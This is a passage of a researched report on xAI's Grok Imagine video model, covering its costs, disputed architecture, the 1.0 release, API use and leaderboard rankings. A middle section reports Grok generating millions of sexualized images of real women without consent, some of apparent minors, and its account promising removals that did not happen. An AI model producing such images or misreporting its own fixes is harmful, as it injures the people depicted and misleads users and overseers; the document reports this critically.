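| Transferring 5 petabytes out once | $230,000 | Host |
| Total for storage and transfer | a few million dollars a month | He |

The total He gives is plausible if the team trains often. Storing 10 petabytes costs $200,000 a month, and each transfer costs $460,000. Each training run has to fetch the data at least once, so four runs in a month would bring the bill to about $2 million, excluding chips.

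None of this is what xAI actually paid. xAI has its own data center, and He agreed that storing the data there would save a lot of money, though companies that build data centers for AI chips may not plan for so much storage.

Training a video model, He estimated, costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model. Cosmos was trained on tens of trillions of visual tokens. LTX-2, an open video model, has 19 billion parameters, and developers were also trying mixture-of-experts designs with hundreds of billions of parameters, about 20 billion of them active at a time.

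### Does Aurora make the videos?

Many descriptions of Grok Imagine say its videos come from Aurora, the autoregressive image model xAI introduced in December 2024. If they are right, the model predicts a clip piece by piece and relies little on denoising or step distillation.

The claim appeared before the August launch. The Indian trade publication afaqs! reported that "Grok" had announced a video tool "powered by the Aurora engine", and AllThings.How's *Grok Announces Text-to-Video Feature* called the tool "Aurora-powered". It is unclear who made the announcement. It may have been the chatbot, which answers questions on X under the name Grok and can easily be wrong about xAI's unreleased products.

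Companies that rent the model to developers later supplied the technical detail. Atlas Cloud's *How to Use Grok Imagine Video Generation to Create Cinematic AI Clips* describes Aurora as a mixture-of-experts network that predicts the next token in "a unified stream of text, image, video, and audio data". xAI's own 2024 description was similar but covered only text and images. Activant Capital, an investment firm, calls Grok Imagine the clearest example of an autoregressive video model.

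On points that outsiders can check, these companies are not very reliable:

- CometAPI, which places version 0.9 in the "Grok / Aurora family", wrote that earlier versions made silent clips or needed separate audio tools. Cheung (2025), in *xAI launches 'Grok Imagine' video generator*, reported native sound on the day of the August launch, and Musk was discussing its quality two days later.
- ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Video* credits the autoregressive design with a generation time of about 17 seconds. Autoregressive models tend to be slow, and xAI itself gave a time of more than 40 seconds for a six-second clip at 720p from the model before version 1.5.
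- Atlas Cloud's *Grok Imagine Video Text-to-Video* attributes the clips to an autoregressive model and also says that it makes them "in a single forward pass". Taken literally, these contradict each other, because an autoregressive model needs a new pass for every piece it predicts.

Aurora may still make the videos. But the resellers who say so may have copied the claim from one another, so the fact that many of them repeat it adds little evidence.

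xAI has been almost silent on the subject. There is no known technical report on any version of Grok Imagine. xAI's announcement of the API in January 2026 speaks of "native video-audio generation" and names neither Aurora nor any other design. About version 1.5, the company said that sound effects, ambience and dialogue come from "the same pass". That suggests one system for picture and sound, but a diffusion model like LTX-2 would fit the description as well as an autoregressive one.

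He's account suggests that the model uses diffusion. He presented denoising as the standard way to build a video model and had just built one that way at Nvidia. When one host suggested that Grok makes pictures quickly mainly because of distillation and faster inference, He replied that there were "a bunch of things" and listed distillation among them, which would make sense for a diffusion model. This evidence is indirect, since language models are also distilled, though in a different way, and the question was about pictures rather than video. One host concluded that Grok's image model was not an autoregressive language model with a diffusion component attached, a design he attributed to Google's and OpenAI's image generators, but He answered, "I cannot comment on that."

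A model can use both methods, as in that hybrid design, with a language model planning the picture token by token and a diffusion component producing the pixels. xAI might also use Aurora for the still picture and a separate diffusion model to animate it. This would explain how the claim about Aurora arose, because in August 2025 every video started from a still. Diffusion is the better guess for the part of version 0.9 that produces motion, but that guess is based on one engineer's choice of examples.

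### The clips of August 2025

Even less is known about v0.1. He called version 0.9 "Grok Imagine's first model", so it is unclear which model had made the clips for the previous two months. Hotshot's model is an obvious candidate because it was finished and its developers had been at xAI since March. Atlas Cloud says that Grok Imagine builds on Hotshot's technology, but gives no evidence. Another possibility is that the new team released an early trial version, since Patel had probably been at xAI since April.

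Aurora looks less likely. Cheung reported a claim that Grok Imagine produced a video in a quarter to half the time an AI image takes. If Aurora had predicted both token by token, a video should have taken much longer than an image, because it contains many more tokens. But the claim was advertising and may have compared Grok's videos with other companies' images.

### What xAI has disclosed about its data

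xAI has published summaries of the training data for some of its other models. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but describes a model that outputs only text. xAI's *Public summary of training content Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026) reports more than a million hours of audio, some of it from social media videos. Both show that the company collects the kind of material a video generator needs. Neither shows what went into Grok Imagine.

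In the job advertisement *Video Tutor*, xAI seeks people to help train Grok on video and prefers applicants with experience in visual effects, such as combining footage from several sources or tracking motion. The advertisement lists Grok Imagine among the tools that applicants might know, so it probably dates from after the launch and offers little evidence of how the team made version 0.9.

A California law has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule before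 the end of 2026. If xAI loses, it may have to describe the videos it used, but it could still keep the model's design secret because the law is about data.

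## Sexualized images made with Grok, and xAI's restrictions, December 2025 to January 2026

In the five weeks before xAI released version 1.0, Grok posted millions of sexualized images on X. Many were photos of real women that strangers had asked it to alter.

### From May 2025 to New Year's Eve

Users on X could have Grok edit a photo in someone else's post by replying to the post, tagging Grok's account and describing the change. The account then posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread. The person in the photo did not have to agree. This made it easy to produce nonconsensual sexualized images, meaning pictures or videos that show a real person undressed or in a sexual way without their consent.

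NPR (2026) traces the problem to May 2025, two months after xAI introduced photo editing, when the researcher Kolina Koltai noted that Grok would make sexually explicit images when users on X requested them. Such requests increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms. On December 28, Grok's account posted an "apology" for sexualizing two girls aged about 12 to 16.

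X also made editing easier by adding an "edit image" button on December 29, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. DW reported that complaints began to pour in after the button was introduced. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

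The reporters link the jump to Musk's posts, but the button probably contributed too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, separately estimated that Grok posted 4.6 million images in the 11 days from December 29. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on December 29 and 30, well above the average for the period before Musk's posts. Both totals are rounded, so the comparison is rough.

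Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to undress her and assumed it would not. Grok's pictures of her nearly naked soon spread on X, and when she protested, other users asked for more explicit ones, she told Reuters (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, 2026).

*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star, describes a 23-year-old student whose photo two strangers had altered. She and her friends reported the images to X and received no response. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

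Most of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, often transparent or very small, and some added sexual poses or props. Some users wanted to humiliate people in other ways. One had Grok mock a performer for having had cancer, and Indicator reported that Grok sexualized a photo of a woman who had just been killed. A few requests targeted men or politicians, and one targeted a monkey.

### Counting the images on X

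Reuters made the first count on January 2. Its reporters reviewed public requests to Grok during ten minutes at midday US Eastern Time and found 102 attempts to edit photos of people to show them in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more, a little over a quarter of the attempts.

The reporters read the requests, so their count shows what users wanted and how often they got it, but it is much less useful for estimating the total. Twenty-eight pictures in ten minutes would be about 170 an hour, far below the later estimates. The numbers may have risen over the following days, and Reuters probably did not see every request. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, had found a similarly low rate on December 31, about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute among the images it observed.

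*Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), analyzed 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 in response to requests from about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate each person's gender and age and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as a bikini or underwear. In this analysis, 53% of the images showed minimal attire, and 81% of the people dressed that way appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions.

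Gemini classified the people in 2% of the images, or about 400, as 18 or younger. This figure includes every picture of a young person, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud looked through these images and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some very young, in minimal attire. Many of the other cases involved teenagers who had posted harmless pictures of themselves, which men then asked Grok to sexualize or degrade.

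Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from users who had not written the original post. That fits the many complaints about strangers. But the figure covers all kinds of requests, including ordinary questions, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for a picture, so it is not an exact measure of how many of the sexualized images were nonconsensual.

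The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the other top five websites for such content. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share applies to the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour overall, whereas the New York Times count averages about 20,000. Either Oh chose a quieter day or her collection missed many images.

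For their own estimate, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted, and a second to classify those images as sexual or not. They then reviewed some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used an AI tool on a smaller, random sample. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center's definition of "sexualized" included swimwear and underwear as well as sexual poses and fluids.

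| Source | Dates | Images analyzed | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 – Jan. 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 – Jan. 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 – 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized women | 41% |
| Oh | Jan. 5 – 6 | One day's images | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

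The shares differ partly because the sources used different definitions. The New York Times counted only images of women and called its estimate conservative. Its 41% share of all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million. The Center's 65% of 4.6 million gives about three million, or 190 a minute. I most trust the range between these two estimates, because they rest on large or random samples and a count of all the images Grok posted.

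Neither total is a count of victims or of nonconsensual images. The Center did not analyze the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented the person, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had agreed. If a woman had Grok change the background of her own beach photo, the resulting image would have counted. The cases that reporters and Bouchaud documented make it very likely that a large share of the images were nonconsensual, but nobody has measured that share.

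The Center's sample contained 101 sexualized images of people who were clearly under 18, from which it estimated a total of 23,338. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found fewer than a third as many such images in a sample of the same size. The Center's sample is the better basis for a total because it was random and covered the peak, though both studies had to judge age by appearance. Of the 101 images, 29 were still public on January 15 (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its own web address.

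Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok exceeded that number many times over within days. This compares only volume, because the forum hosted sexual videos, while Grok's account mostly posted still pictures of people in little clothing.

### What users made with Grok Imagine

All of these counts cover still pictures on X. Grok Imagine also made videos, which people could generate in private on Grok's own app and website.

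On January 7, Wired reported that people were using the app and website to make far more graphic material than Grok posted on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics had reviewed about 800 items recovered from the app and website, and almost 10% of them appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activities.

This is the most serious finding of the period and the hardest to generalize from. The 800 items were not a random sample but the ones outsiders could recover, and people who make extreme clips may be more likely to share them, so we cannot say that 10% of Grok Imagine's output was of this kind. The reviewers also had to judge age by appearance, and some of the people shown may not exist. But even a few dozen such items would show that xAI's filters failed on material that almost every developer prohibits.

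AI Forensics later analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity, and some showed deepfakes of politicians or people who appeared to be minors. The group reported these items to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of child abuse material. Its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so they may not be representative of Grok's use overall.

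The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that identifies child abuse material, independently found similar content. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 with Grok Imagine. The foundation's analysts confirmed that the images were criminal under British law and said they appeared to come from the tool, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) noted that the foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal from Grok's account on X.

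The public flood on X therefore did not include the most extreme material. This matters for judging xAI's restrictions, which mostly applied to X.

### Musk's first response and the limit of January 9

xAI answered questions from the press with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Grok's account was more forthcoming. In the first days of January it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". But a chatbot writes the account's posts, and they are poor evidence of what the company was doing. Grok often apologized to victims and promised to remove images that then stayed online.

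On January 2, Musk responded with laughing emojis to pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. The next day he wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would be punished the same way as people who uploaded it. X's Safety account repeated this and, according to Fortune (2026), said X removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement.

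This put the responsibility on users. Many of the images may also have been legal in some places, so a threat against illegal content would not have deterred everyone. Critics thought the system should refuse such requests. Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were making "a good-faith effort" to do so. ChatGPT refused to alter photos of real people in this way when Bloomberg tested it.

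xAI could hardly say that it had no warning. In August the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had predicted a "torrent" of deepfakes. AI Forensics added that users did not have to trick the system, since simple requests were enough. In the meantime the traffic was good for X. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote on January 6 that the past four days had brought the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images.

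On January 9 (January 8, according to Conger and colleagues), Grok's account began telling users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that these functions had been free on X with daily limits, and that Grok's own app remained free. NPR found that non-paying users on X could still make a few such pictures before X asked them to subscribe for $8 a month.

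The number of images fell substantially. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made almost all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A subscription may still deter some abuse because paying makes it harder to remain anonymous, which was the reason xAI gave for the change.

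The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire also fell, from about half around New Year to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. xAI had probably also tightened its filters before it announced anything, since charging for the feature does not obviously explain the drop. Paying users could have kept making the same kinds of pictures. NPR's review also suggests that the filters changed early, but it found that Grok had stopped posting scantily clad women "several days into 2026". That is hard to reconcile with Oh's count for January 5 and 6 unless the change came right afterwards.

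### The ban of January 14

On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, "literally zero". His denial covered only nude images, while most of the images of minors that researchers had found on X showed them in swimwear or other scant clothing. But the Internet Watch Foundation had announced on January 8 that it had found topless images of minors.

Later that day X announced new restrictions, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes. They had three parts:

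- Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to everyone, including subscribers.
- Only subscribers could create or edit any images through Grok's account.
- In places where such images are illegal, X would block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, both through Grok's account and in the Grok section of X.

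X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The announcement covered Grok on X but not the separate app and website, where the most explicit material came from.

Reporters began testing the restrictions at once. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on January 15 that, according to multiple reports, the ban on edits was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) wrote that it was reportedly easy to bypass. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in other close-fitting clothes. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

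AI Forensics also found that, as of January 20, people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals. On January 26, CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that such edits still worked in the app and for verified X users in Britain, the United States and the European Union. This suggests X had not applied the ban to all its own features, or had applied it inconsistently.

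Reuters (2026) ran the most systematic test. Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the new restrictions, and in some of them stated explicitly that the person in the photo did not consent. The news aggregator Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* gives the results:

| Round | Prompts | Sexualized images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
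| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The decline may reflect better filters, but the test used so few prompts that chance could also explain it. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused all comparable requests, so developers evidently could prevent most such output with existing methods. The test is consistent with the fall in sexualized images on X, because the restrictions applied to public posts and Grok still produced such images in private chats. Private images draw less attention, but users can still save and share them.

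Apple and Google could have pressured xAI by removing Grok and X from their app stores. Both companies prohibit apps that undress people, and 28 advocacy groups asked them to act. Engadget noted that neither company had removed Grok or X as of January 22, although they had removed similar apps from other developers.

### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

While regulators in Europe and California opened investigations, three Southeast Asian governments cut off access to Grok. Indonesia was the first country to do so, on January 10. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' security online. Malaysia followed on January 11.

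The Philippines announced a block on January 15, the day after X's new restrictions, and imposed it on January 16 under its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. The government restored access on January 21, after xAI committed to removing certain tools over child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X announced additional safety measures.

Both governments acted on what the companies had announced or promised. The CBS News test a few days later showed that such promises were unreliable, at least in Britain, the United States and the EU. The Malaysian and Philippine versions may have been stricter, since X blocked some functions by country, but there is no published test from either country.

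Indonesia kept its block the longest, for about three weeks. It restored access on February 1, the day before xAI released version 1.0.

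## The release of version 1.0, 28 January to 2 February 2026

xAI released the new video model in two steps. On January 28, 2026, it opened an API for developers, and on February 2 it announced version 1.0 to users of Grok and X.

Some people had received part of the upgrade even earlier. On January 21, Musk wrote that Grok Imagine now made 10-second videos "with better video and much better audio", according to Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026). The user whose post he shared said the full rollout was still to come and nobody could choose a clip's length yet.

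xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) date the video API to January 28. Developers could rent the model from xAI or through five partner companies: fal, ComfyUI, InVideo, Flora and HeyGen. In a post on X the next day, which TestingCatalog (2026) reproduced, xAI called it "the world's fastest, and most powerful video API", although *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists two faster competitors.

xAI introduced version 1.0 as "our biggest leap yet" on February 2, the day SpaceX bought the company. Musk shared the announcement and wrote that version 1.0 was "now in wide release", according to Storyboard18 (2026). His wording suggests that a gradual rollout ended that day, since he had announced the longer clips 12 days earlier.

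xAI did not use the number 1.0 when it announced the API, and developers request the model under the name "grok-imagine-video". Reports generally treat the API and the app as running the same model. This is probably right, because xAI cited the API model's benchmark results when it launched version 1.0.

### What changed from version 0.9

The maximum clip length rose from six seconds to 10. Dunya News' *xAI launches 10-second video generation in Grok Imagine* (2026) gives the old limit as five seconds, but most accounts give six.

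The resolution rose to 720p. xAI did not state the earlier resolution in its launch post, but 480p is a reasonable guess because the API still offers it as the lower setting. If so, each widescreen frame went from 854 × 480 pixels to 1280 × 720, or 2.25 times as many pixels. With the four extra seconds, a full-length clip would contain 3.75 times as many pixels as before, and a transformer's attention would have to compare about 14 times as many pairs of elements.

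The change in sound is harder to judge. Version 0.9 could already make people talk and sing with matching lip movements. For version 1.0, xAI promised "emotional and expressive voices", as quoted in eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026), and background music that suited the scene. xAI supported this with two clips of speaking characters, but TechSpot (2026) found that they also showed how difficult lip-syncing remained.

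xAI also claimed a "huge leap in prompt following". Users could now send a follow-up prompt to adjust a clip without starting over, according to Storyboard18. The company suggested everyday uses too, such as animating pets or old family photos.

### Limits in the app and the API

Some descriptions of version 1.0 give its maximum length as 10 seconds and others as 15. Both numbers are correct, but the first applies to the app and the second to the API:

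| | App | API, new clip | API, edited clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Up to 10 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds | Same as the source, up to 8.7 seconds |
| Resolution | Up to 720p | 480p or 720p | Same as the source, up to 720p |
| Shape | Portrait, landscape and others | Seven aspect ratios | Same as the source |

The seven aspect ratios were a square, three landscape formats (16:9, 4:3 and 3:2) and the portrait version of each. Ethan He also listed 20:9 in a post on January 31. This was probably a mistake, or a format that xAI soon dropped, because 20:9 does not appear in Glama's *Video Generation and Edit*, a third-party guide from February based on xAI's documentation.

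Developers who don't choose any settings may get different results from different suppliers. xAI's current documentation lists a default of eight seconds at 480p, while fal's *Xai Grok Imagine Video API* lists six seconds at 720p. Setting the length and resolution explicitly avoids this difference when comparing clips from the two.

### From request to finished file

One of the examples in xAI's documentation is a clip of a crystal-powered rocket taking off from the red dunes of Mars. To make it, a developer's program goes through four steps:

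1. It sends xAI's server the prompt, the name of the model and the settings, in this case 10 seconds, 16:9 and 720p. It also sends a secret key that identifies the developer's account.
2. The server replies with a request ID, a long string of letters and digits. At this point there is no video yet.
3. The program sends the ID to the server and receives the status of the job. If the status is "pending", it waits a few seconds and tries again.
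4. Once the status is "done", the reply includes a web address, from which the program downloads the clip as an MP4 file.

The program has to keep checking because a video can take several minutes to generate. In an ordinary web request, the program keeps a connection open until the reply arrives. But servers and networks often close idle connections, and the program would then have no way to collect the finished clip. With an ID, it can reconnect at any time and check the same job.

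A program can repeatedly check whether the clip is ready from anywhere. The server can't easily notify a program running on someone's laptop, because such a program usually has no public address. Each check takes very little work compared with making a video, and a two-minute job checked every five seconds would need about 24 checks.

Developers can also use xAI's software library to do the checking. Its Python version checks once a second and stops after 10 minutes, unless the developer sets a different limit.

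The web address is temporary, so the program should save the file promptly. In March, xAI began accepting video jobs in large batches, and the addresses for the resulting videos expire after an hour.

If a job fails, the program receives an error code and a short explanation. One code means that the server is overloaded and the developer should try again later. xAI uses another code both for videos that its moderation has blocked and for technical mistakes such as an overlong prompt, so developers can't tell from the codes alone how often moderation blocks requests.

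Because every job has its own ID, a program can run several at once. A developer might request three versions of the same scene and keep the best. xAI said its partners had asked for this kind of experimentation, and that good quality was of limited use to them if each attempt was slow and expensive.

### Editing an existing clip

Editing lets a user change one detail of a clip by starting from the existing video. If the user instead changes the prompt and generates the clip again, the model makes new random choices, so the face, the room and the camera movement may change too. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, said in xAI's announcement that its users could now improve clips within minutes "instead of completely leaving it to luck".

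The API offered several kinds of edit:

- Adding an object. In xAI's documentation, the prompt "Give the woman a silver necklace" changes a clip of a woman waving. The necklace has to move with her in every frame.
- Removing an object. Glama suggests removing a car from a street. The model then has to invent the part of the street that the car had hidden.
- Swapping one object for another, such as a red car for a blue motorcycle. The motorcycle should follow the car's path although it has a different shape.
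- Restyling the whole video, for instance as a moving watercolor. fal gives the example of adding color to a clip.
- Changing the scene, as from golden sunshine to winter or fog. The model has to adjust the light on everything in the picture, including people.
- Driving a character with a recorded performance. Ellis (2026), in *xAI Launches Grok Imagine API for Video Generation*, describes this as mapping a user's movements onto a character. Someone could film themselves waving, and a cartoon robot would wave in the same way.

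xAI also advertised turning black-and-white sketches into animations, and changing the color of a product in an advertisement.

The performance function is the hardest to assess. The examples in xAI's *Video Editing* are a necklace, a hat and a change of clothing color, and none involves a performance. The user may upload the recording as the source and ask the model to replace the person with a character, which would make the function a form of swapping.

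An edited clip keeps the length and shape of its source, so users cannot choose either. The source can be no longer than 8.7 seconds, so users must trim a full 10-second clip from the app before editing it through the API. fal cuts the source to eight seconds and shrinks it to the area of a 480p picture. This discards more than half the pixels of a 720p clip before the model begins, even if the result comes out at 720p.

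xAI advises users to specify what should stay the same. In its example, the user asks for a red dress and then tells the model to keep the woman's face, hands, pose and background exactly as they were. This suggests that the model generates the whole picture again, and that details the user does not mention can drift.

A tool that can change the color of a woman's dress could also remove the dress if the filters allowed it. xAI did not mention safeguards in its January 28 announcement, two weeks after X had restricted Grok's edits of photos of real people. In its documentation, xAI says only that videos are "subject to content policy review".

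Reports differ on whether these functions were also available in the app. eWeek attributes them to the API, while Gadgetbyte Nepal's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 for AI-Powered video creation* (2026) describes them as part of version 1.0. The difference may be small in practice, since app users could ask for changes with follow-up prompts.

### Joining clips into longer films

Dogan Ural, xAI's "creative ambassador", made a 50-second film in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello for a large audience. Clips were limited to 10 seconds, so he needed at least five. TechSpot cited his film as an example of how users could keep characters and scenes visually consistent across several shots.

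Ural promotes the product, so his film is better evidence of what a skilled user can achieve than of what most people will get. The story also makes the clips easier to join. Viewers expect the light and camera angle to change when a film cuts from a room to the sky and then to a concert hall, so the android only has to remain recognizable.

Another user made a cartoon, almost a minute long, about a man who spends the day at home drinking coffee and playing chess against himself. The user combined several AI tools, so the result doesn't show what Grok could do alone.

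Joining clips is much harder when the action is supposed to continue without a cut. *Grok Can Now Extend AI Videos* (2026), a post on the blog of the Tesla accessories shop BASENOR, points out that lighting, motion and the position of objects all have to carry over. A new clip that starts from the last frame of the old one gets only part of this information.

If a clip ends with a child halfway up on a swing, the last frame shows where the child is, but not which way the swing is moving or how fast. If the model generates the wrong direction, the swing suddenly reverses at the join. Objects outside the frame cause a similar problem. If the camera has moved away from a table and returns to it in the next clip, the table may be somewhere else or missing.

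The last frame may also be the worst one to start from. Oliver Campbell, who works at the game company Capcom, put a cartoon character into a fast, realistic scene. He found that version 1.0 could maintain the mixture of styles at first, but that the picture degraded and was "very messy at 10 seconds". A new clip that starts from that frame will have the same mistakes at its beginning. Creators can reduce the problem by cutting off the end of a clip and continuing from an earlier frame, though they lose some footage.

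xAI added a function for extending clips to the app on March 2. Users could continue from any frame they chose, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Launches New Grok Feature to Extend AI-Generated Videos*, so they could skip a messy ending. In the API, a developer can add two to 10 seconds to a clip and get both parts back as a single file, as xAI's *Video Extension* (2026) explains.

### First reactions

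Much of the early praise is weak evidence of the model's quality, because xAI chose which favorable comments from its five partners to publish, and the partners were offering the model to their own customers. The more specific comments are still useful. ComfyUI, whose software artists use to combine AI models, liked the results for retro anime and cyberpunk. Flora, which makes a design tool, recommended the model for the early stages of a project, when people want to try many ideas quickly.

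The American Bazaar reported mixed reactions from users. It quoted an enthusiastic post that compared version 1.0 to an AI that had "finally learned to daydream" but did not describe any clips. Other users said the model had not met their expectations.

The complaints are more informative. Campbell's clip was at its worst at the 10-second mark, so his criticism applies to the new length itself. Gadgetbyte Nepal reported that the model did poorly when objects had to interact, particularly if the user supplied the starting picture. These complaints come from a few tests, so they show what kinds of mistakes the model made but not how often it made them.

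Some reporters were more interested in the timing, because several regulators were still investigating Grok's sexualized images. Business Today (2026) wrote that the launch came "at an odd time". Some X users had already raised the same concern when Musk announced 10-second clips in January, while others welcomed the improvement.

Social Media Today (2026) also questioned the timing, and doubted that better tools would turn many users into filmmakers, because writing a good film takes talent and years of practice. In its launch post, xAI reported a total of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, without a breakdown. The outlet asked how many were sexual and how many showed people who had not wanted to appear in them.

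## How version 1.0 ranked against Veo 3.1 and Sora 2

Early reviewers judged version 1.0 from a few clips each, whereas video arenas collect thousands of votes from people who don't know which model made each clip. xAI cited two arenas, those run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and by Arena, formerly LMArena. At launch, Grok Imagine ranked first in three of their four categories and fourth in the other. On Arena, however, it was practically tied with Google's Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, the higher-priced version of OpenAI's Sora 2.

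### From two clips to a rating

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, created Arena to compare AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, such as "a dog catches a frisbee on a beach", and can add a picture for the models to animate. According to Arena, two anonymous models each make a clip, and the visitor votes for the better one. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis also had a public page where visitors chose between two clips.

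Both arenas turn the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival − own)/400))

Two models with the same score should each get 50% of the votes. A model that is 100 points ahead should get 64%, and one that is 400 points ahead should get 91%.

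To find the scores, an arena uses the formula in reverse. If voters preferred model A to model B in 60 of 100 votes, A should be about 70 points ahead. If B also beat C by 60 to 40, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win 69% of the votes between them. Real votes are less consistent. If A won only 65% of the votes against C, no three scores would match all the results. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the usual solution, a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the scores that make all the votes, taken together, most probable. Arena also uses this type of model.

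Only the gaps between scores matter, because an arena could add 500 points to every score without changing any prediction. Artificial Analysis, for example, now fixes one of Kling's models at 1,000. Arenas can choose different baselines, so their scores are not comparable.

Another set of voters would produce slightly different scores, so Arena gives each score a confidence interval. A score of 1,357 ± 12, for instance, means that the model's true score is probably between 1,345 and 1,369. Arena used to calculate these intervals by drawing many random samples from its votes and recalculating the scores for each. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same answer faster, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

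### The rankings at launch

xAI listed its text-to-video place on Artificial Analysis as of January 28. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives the scores on Arena and adds that Grok was also first in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, ahead of Veo 3.1.

| Leaderboard | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | 1st | 4th (Fast version) | 9th |
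| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | 1st | Below Grok | – |
| Arena, text-to-video | 4th (1,362) | 1,371 | 1,369 |
| Arena, image-to-video | 1st (1,400) | 1,395 | Not ranked |

xAI's list also put Google's older Veo 3 fifth and the standard Sora 2 twelfth. It left out the standard version of Veo 3.1. It also gave places without scores, and a first place can rest on a lead of one point or a hundred.

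A third site, Design Arena, ranked Grok first in video, image-to-video and video editing, according to AIgazine's *xAI Grok Imagine Hits #1 Across 3 Video AI Design Arena Categories*. This evidence is weaker because the article relied on a commentator called XFreeze.

Grok nearly ties Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro on Arena. In image-to-video, it leads Veo by five points, so it would be expected to win 50.7% of votes between the two. In text-to-video, it trails Veo by nine points and Sora by seven, so Veo would be expected to win 51.3% of votes against it and Sora 51.0%.

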